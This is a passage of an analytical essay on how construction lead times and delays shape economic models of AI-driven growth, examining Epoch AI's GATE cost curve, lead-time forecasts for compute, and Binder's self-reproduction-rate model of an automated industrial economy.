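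American companies that build large gas plants face this problem to some extent, but those that build solar farms and data centres don't, because they have had steady work. A gas plant is much simpler than a reactor, and many of its parts arrive preassembled, so the first few new ones should not take ten years. But most of the managers who handled the 2002 boom have retired or changed jobs, and the industry, which planned only 6 GW for 2026, will need several years to train enough people to build 57 GW a year again.

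## What models of AI growth assume about construction delays

China added 16% to its generating capacity in its record year. Some economists and AI researchers have modelled much faster growth, in which the stock of chips, or even of factories and machines in general, doubles every year or so. When growth is that fast, a construction delay of a year or two changes a model's results a lot, but modellers represent the delay in very different ways, such as a higher price, a longer wait between rounds of investment, or a fixed time before new capital produces anything.

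### GATE turns delay into a price

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how AI investment and economic growth increase each other. Companies buy computing power, AI systems trained with it take over more tasks, output grows, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power. An imaginary planner sets the level of investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

The planner can add chips as fast as it likes but pays more for each one when it hurries. Let $x$ be two years multiplied by the computing power added per year as a share of the existing stock. The planner then pays the normal price of the hardware multiplied by

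$$\frac{(1+x)^4-1}{4x}.$$

| Added per year, as a share of the stock | Average price, as a multiple of normal | Price of the last chip added |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |

The cost rises much faster than the quadratic adjustment costs in ordinary investment models. *GATE* also assumes that 30% of chips fail or become obsolete every year, so even a planner who only replaced those chips would pay 2.3 times the normal price.

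The two-year timescale comes from VerWey's construction times for chip plants. The exponent of 4 is a judgement by Epoch, which used a quadratic curve for ordinary capital and assumed that the chip supply chain must be much harder to expand. Neither number is based on evidence of what buyers have paid for speed, and Epoch gives wide ranges for both, 3 to 5 for the exponent and one to four years for the timescale. Across those ranges, the multiple for a planner adding 100% a year could be from 2.3 to 156.

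Using construction time to set a price also turns a delay into a cost. As in other models with convex costs, a planner with enough money can get the chips immediately, however long the plants take to build.

### Testing the curve against the chip market

OpenAI's spending on computing rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to roughly $13 billion a year later, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI treats this as 2.2-fold annual growth in OpenAI's computing stock, and the world's stock of AI chips has probably grown at a broadly similar pace. GATE uses continuous time, in which that growth is a rate of 79% a year. Replacing old chips adds another 30%, so gross additions are 109% of the stock and the formula gives a price nearly 12 times normal.

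GATE bases its normal price on Nvidia's H100, which it puts at about $30,000 in one part of the paper and $40,000 in another. If that were the price when buyers are in no hurry, buyers growing at OpenAI's pace would have paid $350,000–460,000 for each chip. Nobody would have bought an H100 at those prices, because it brings in only about $21,000 a year at the rent of $2.40 an hour that Newkirk and colleagues used.

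The calculation starts from the wrong price. Buyers paid $30,000–40,000 when the stock was already more than doubling every year, so this price includes whatever the industry was paying to expand that fast. Multiplying it by 12 counts that cost twice. The price also includes Nvidia's large profit, which is a transfer between companies rather than a cost to the whole economy.

The curve is more useful for estimating the effects of changes from the present pace. If the industry tried to triple its stock of chips every year instead of multiplying it by 2.2, the price of each chip would rise by about 60%, and the industry would spend twice as much to get 28% more new chips. If growth slowed to 50% a year, the price would halve. Steady prices so far don't contradict this, because the price multiple depends on the rate of growth, which has also been fairly steady. A proper test would need a sharp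 change in that rate and records of both prices and waiting times.

Judging by GATE's own starting values, the curve seems too steep. The default stock of computing power at the start of 2025 equals about 320,000 H100s, and the default spending is $200 billion a year. That would buy five million H100s at $40,000 each, but after adjustment costs the planner gets only about 400,000. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that TSMC made one to two million in 2024. The comparison is rough because some of the $200 billion paid for buildings and ordinary cloud computing. Epoch also cut its estimate of the stock to a tenth, reasoning that AI developers could not use all of it. Without that cut, the planner's $200 billion would add 52% to the stock in a year. After subtracting wear, that is far less growth than the industry achieved.

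Even with this steep curve, the optimal choice in GATE is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, according to Epoch's later essay on lead times, which calls the result dubious. If all of that went on computing power, the planner would spend 125 times the default $200 billion but get only about four times as much new capacity in the first year. This is still optimal in the model because the reward for automating the whole economy is enormous and because, in the standard version, the planner is certain the reward will come, as real investors are not.

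### Longer lead times and cautious investors

The essay on lead times argues that growth in computing will slow for two reasons. Investors will not risk trillions of dollars at once on an uncertain return, so they will expand in stages and look at the results of each stage before paying for the next. Each stage will also take longer than the last, because a company that wants more computing power has to start its order further back in the supply chain:

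| What the company has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

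Epoch AI infers from these figures that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025. If that grew 2.2-fold each year, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

Adding a year per tenfold increase leads to a five-year delay, even though a trillion dollars is only 67 times $15 billion, because the added time accumulates over successive rounds of expansion. Suppose OpenAI multiplies its stock by 2.2 in each round and finishes one round before it starts the next. It needs a little over five rounds to reach a trillion dollars. If each round takes a year, it gets there in late 2030. Under Epoch's rule, each round takes about four months longer than the one before, so the expansion takes more than nine years and OpenAI gets there around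 the end of 2034.

If OpenAI did not wait, the total delay would be 1.8 years, the difference between the lead times of the last and first rounds, and the date would be about 2032. OpenAI could avoid this delay too by placing the later orders early enough. The forecast therefore depends much more on whether investors wait than on how long anything takes to build.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. Epoch's main rule is that lead times grow by a year per tenfold increase, but at the end of the essay it allows that they might grow by only four months "instead of 8 months". The same calculation reaches a trillion dollars in mid-2033 if lead times grow by eight months, and in early 2032 if they grow by four. Epoch also notes that a company can keep increasing the size of its largest training run for a year or two after growth in its total computing power slows, by giving that run a larger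 share.

### The forecast in 2026

In 2026 the big buyers are committing before they see results. Alphabet and Meta, for example, have made commitments that run years ahead, so they will order their next capacity long before they learn what their 2026 capacity earns. They could still cut back, as SoftBank did, but they would already have paid large deposits, which a buyer that waited to order would not have.

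The companies waiting to build are suppliers such as TSMC and the turbine makers, which are wary of building too much. A supplier's delay has the same effect on the total as an investor's, so Epoch's argument about investors may also apply to suppliers.

No slowdown is visible yet. The record for power at a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is growth of 2.3 times a year, very close to the growth of OpenAI's stock of computing power a year earlier. But work on the record-setting sites started between 2023 and 2025. If longer lead times are delaying later rounds of construction, the effect should appear in sites that open from about 2028.

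Epoch's individual estimates have had mixed success. Its estimate of four to five years for a new chip plant fits the records well, as plants have taken about three to four years to reach full output in Taiwan and about five in the United States. It was too pessimistic about Meta's Hyperion site, which it expected to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030. Its later data put the site at that size in January 2028. Its estimate for power plants was too low, since a gas plant that needs a new large turbine now takes about six years, twice Epoch's upper figure.

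### How fast machines could copy themselves

Both Epoch models are about computing. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) is a series of essays about how fast the whole physical economy could grow if machines did all the work. Binder is a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving.

Today a company gains little by doubling its factories, because it can't double the number of people who run them. If AI and robots replaced the workers, factories could make more robots along with more factories. Growth would then be limited by the economy's *self-reproduction rate*, the fastest rate at which its capital can grow if all output is reinvested. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this rate in the mid-20th century.

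A hypothetical economy with one product needs 90 cents' worth of machines and buildings to make $1 of output a year. Making that output uses up 45 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement parts. The remaining 45 cents can go towards new machines and buildings, so the economy can grow by 45/90, or 50%, a year.

Binder does the same sum for 398 American industries at once, using government tables from 2017 that record what each industry buys from every other. Let $x$ be the list of all their outputs. The materials they use up are $Ax$, the replacements for worn-out capital are $Dx$, and the capital they need is $Bx$. If everything grows at the rate $g$ and nobody consumes anything, then

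$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx.$$

Only one growth rate satisfies this condition while keeping every industry in the right proportion to the others, and it is the fastest rate the economy can sustain.

With free labour and plants running as they do now, the modelled economy grows at a rate of 0.61 a year, doubling every 1.1 years. Replacing workers with $30,000 robots and rented computing power lowers the rate only to 0.56, because robots and chips are a small part of the total. Running every plant around the clock, as in a war, raises it to 0.79, which doubles the economy every ten and a half months. In an economy growing this fast, construction makes up 20% of output, compared with 5% today, and machinery makes up 17%, compared with 1%.

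An eighteen-country comparison using coarser data gives similar rates for most of the countries, so the result doesn't depend on conditions specific to the United States. The result is more sensitive to energy. Oil would run short after the economy had grown a few times over, and an economy running on solar power and batteries would grow at about 0.45 a year, even at the costs expected for 2030.

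### Growth with a construction delay

So far each new machine starts work the moment somebody makes it. Now suppose that output takes a time $T$ to become working capital. If a unit of capital produces $a$ units of new capital a year, then capital $K$ grows according to

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = a\,K(t-T),$$

because the capital that comes into use today was produced by the smaller stock that existed a time $T$ ago. If the economy grows steadily at the rate $g$, that earlier stock was smaller by a factor of $e^{-gT}$, so

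$$g = a\,e^{-gT}.$$

This equation is the relation between completions and starts in a growing industry, applied to an economy that builds its own productive capacity. The delay and the growth rate appear together on the right-hand side, so a given delay does more harm when the economy is growing faster.

| Delay $T$ | Growth if $a = 1$ | Growth if $a = 2$ | Growth if $a = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
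| None | 1.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 1.13 | 2.65 |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 0.85 | 1.75 |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

With $a = 1$, a one-year delay cuts growth from 1 a year to 0.57. With that delay, making capital twice as productive raises growth only to 0.85, and making it ten times as productive raises growth to 1.75. Better machines help more than faster construction at low growth rates, but faster construction helps more once the economy doubles several times within one construction period.

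In Binder's full model the delay does less damage, because he applies separate delays to structures and equipment, which carry about equal weight. The table gives growth rates with plants running around the clock:

| Delay for structures | No delay for equipment | Six-month delay for equipment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.46 |

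Even with a two-year delay for structures and a six-month delay for equipment, the modelled economy doubles every year and a half. These delays are shorter than the construction times they represent because builders spend money gradually, so the average dollar is tied up for about half the project. A two-year delay therefore corresponds to a building that takes four years.

A chip plant in Taiwan takes 39 to 51 months to go from permits to full output, but the average delay between spending and output is much shorter. Tools account for about 80% of the cost, and crews install them in the last eight months before production, so the average tool is installed only about four months before production starts. The average dollar for the building is spent 14 or 15 months before. Output then rises steadily for one to two years, which adds the equivalent of six to twelve months to both delays. The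 average delay across all spending is therefore 12 to 18 months. Lithography machines take another 12 to 18 months to make, according to Epoch AI. If that is typical of the tools, including manufacturing time brings the average delay to roughly one and a half to two years, at the long end of the delays Binder considers.

His preferred case is faster. It assumes average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment and, with an allowance for costlier mining and energy, gives growth of 0.59 a year, or a doubling every 14 months. People would also want to consume some of the output, and Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a summary for general readers, that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

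Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) reached a similar figure earlier. They expected growth in three stages. At first AI systems would direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would then copy themselves about once a year, and eventually microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

The delay equation is a useful check on the last of these. For capital to double every month, each unit would have to produce about 34,000 new units a year if construction took one year, or 67 if it took three months. Growth that fast is possible only if nothing essential takes more than a few weeks to build, as with bacteria. An economy of concrete buildings and chip plants cannot grow that fast by becoming more efficient.

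### Getting there from today's economy

The self-reproduction rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The present American economy has too many stores and offices and too few foundries and machine shops, so it would have to change that mix before it could reach that rate.

Binder modelled this change with 71 broad industries, keeping people's consumption at its present level. Energy production is slow to expand because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. With no construction delays and plants running around the clock, it first doubles after 2.4 years. With average delays of four to six months, the first doubling takes about four years and the second only about two more. With an average delay of one year, which means projects take about two years, the first doubling takes 5.6 years.

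The delay has a larger effect here than in steady growth because the steps come in sequence. Machine makers have to expand before they can equip more turbine factories, and those factories have to expand before anyone can build more power plants. Adding a year of delay postpones the first doubling by more than three years.

These delays include the time to make and build things but not the time spent in a queue. Leaving queues out is right for the long-run growth rate. A buyer who waits three years for a production slot has not yet used any steel or labour, so the wait does not tie up capital as a half-finished factory does. There would also be little reason for queues to form if every supplier grew in step with its customers.

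The omission is more serious in the first few years. A queue forms when one supplier has less capacity than its customers need. Binder's transition model limits each industry to its installed capacity, but it has only 71 industries, so it counts the foundries that cast turbine blades as part of a much larger group. If most of that group has spare capacity and the blade foundries have none, the model will show power supply growing sooner than it can.

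The model also assumes that its planner knows the future. In an economy growing at 0.6 a year, a buyer who has to order three years ahead must plan for an economy six times its present size. Turbine makers have hesitated to plan for a market that grows by half. If suppliers planned for less growth than occurred, as they did before 2024, shortages would slow the transition even though every factory could have been ready in time.

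### Chips and chains of tools

A common objection to Binder's result is that the supply of advanced chips could not double every year. In steady growth, every essential industry has to expand at the same rate. If ASML expands by 30% a year, its output of EUV machines will take 2.6 years to double, more than twice as long as Binder's economy.

The usual reply is that a chip shortage would hardly matter, because chips would be so productive that an automated economy would not need many. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a server with eight AI chips does the thinking of about 130 workers, so about ten million of these chips could replace the whole American workforce. TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024 and makes considerably more AI chips now.

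But the figure of 130 workers depends on an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, and plausible values span four orders of magnitude. If an AI system needed 100 times as much computing as the central estimate, a server would replace only 1.3 workers and take almost five years to earn back its cost, and replacing the workforce would require about a billion chips. When Binder assumes that robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, but he does not report a case with computing 100 times as expensive. The objection is therefore stronger the more computing early AI workers need.

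The tables also don't show what makes chips unusual. Binder's data on how much capital an industry needs cover only about 70 groups, so the model gives a chip plant the same capital per dollar of output as the electronics industry as a whole. The tables describe the United States in 2017, and the model treats it as a closed economy, though the country has never made a complete EUV machine. Expanding such an industry takes more money and time than the average used in Binder's calculation.

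A more general argument, from 2023, is that making tools requires other tools, so the steps must happen one after another. If a new polishing machine takes 12 months to make, a set of mirrors 9 months, a lithography machine another 9, and installation and qualification at the chip plant 8, the first chips that depend on the polishing machine arrive after 38 months.

This is right about a single order, but not about an industry that is already growing. Polishing machines, mirrors, lithography machines and chip plants can all be in production at the same time, with each company using equipment that its supplier began earlier. Output at every stage can double each year if each company starts early enough. The supply chain then limits how quickly the industry can respond to unexpected demand. With annual doubling, the maker of polishing machines would have to prepare for chip output nine times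 today's, and if its forecast was too low, the shortage would take years to correct.

A new kind of tool is different because no one is producing it yet. If robots needed a type of motor that no factory made, the machine tools would have to be built first, then the motor factory, and then the robots.

### If some work still needs people

Most of the disagreement about growth concerns automation rather than construction. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research, because machines could then make more machines. If production is only partly automated, the result depends on how essential the remaining human tasks are.

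Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, use the term "weak links" for tasks that limit total output. In their model, tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so doing one much better adds little to output if the others don't improve. For example, more chips add little to a data centre project that has too few electricians.

Binder answers that people whose jobs disappear can move to the tasks that machines can't do. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and by then he expects AI to have taken over the remaining tasks. At a continuous growth rate of 0.59 a year, 20-fold growth would take about five years.

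The arithmetic is right only if the workers can do the remaining jobs. An accountant who lost a job at the start of the boom and retrained as an electrician might not qualify until the boom was nearly over. *GATE* calculates two extremes, one in which workers move instantly to any task and one in which they never move. The actual outcome would be somewhere in between, and probably nearer the second for skilled construction trades in the first few years.

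Construction also faces delays that more people would not fix, such as slow planning decisions. Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but doubts that it could stop it, because a state or country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. This is a reason to expect some places to allow rapid construction eventually, but it gives little indication of how soon, and the chip plants and their suppliers are in only a few countries.

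### Whether AI and robots will shorten construction

The models would give higher growth rates if automation also sped up construction. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews working around the clock, with AI managing deliveries, could build a large industrial building in three to six months. Most factories take one to two years today, though Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Epoch AI also mentions that robots could speed up construction and AI could improve designs, but calls both ideas very speculative.

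Nobody has yet built a large plant this way, so we can only judge the claim by which causes of delay automation would remove. Robots could work at night without extra pay and would not need housing near a remote site. They could help most where builders are short of skilled people, as TSMC was in Arizona. They would help less in Taiwan, where crews already work around the clock.

As automation speeds up other work, the steps it can't speed up, such as the hardening of concrete, soon account for most of the construction time. If AI and robots did three-quarters of a 24-month project ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the project would still take almost eight months.

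If AI-assisted permits and design took one month instead of six, robots built the plant in four months instead of 13, and installation and qualification took five months instead of eight, a chip plant in Taiwan would begin production after 10 months instead of 27. If AI also found the faults in three rounds of corrections instead of six, ramp-up would take nine months instead of 18, and the plant would reach full output after 19 months instead of 45. These reductions are all generous guesses, but together they would bring the plant to full output only a little over twice as fast, which is far short of a tenfold speedup.

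Some of the gain could come before there are many robots. In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's stages, AI systems direct human workers. Using video from a worker's camera, an AI system might guide a newcomer through connecting a chipmaking tool, check the work, and detect that two pipes would collide before anyone cut them. That would ease the shortage of experienced people and reduce rework, but it wouldn't change how many workers fit in a room.

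Robot crews would come later, because factories have to make the robots first. Binder expects production to rise from near zero to tens of millions of robots within a few years of AI matching human workers. During those years, people would build most of the robot factories, chip plants and power stations, at close to today's speeds.
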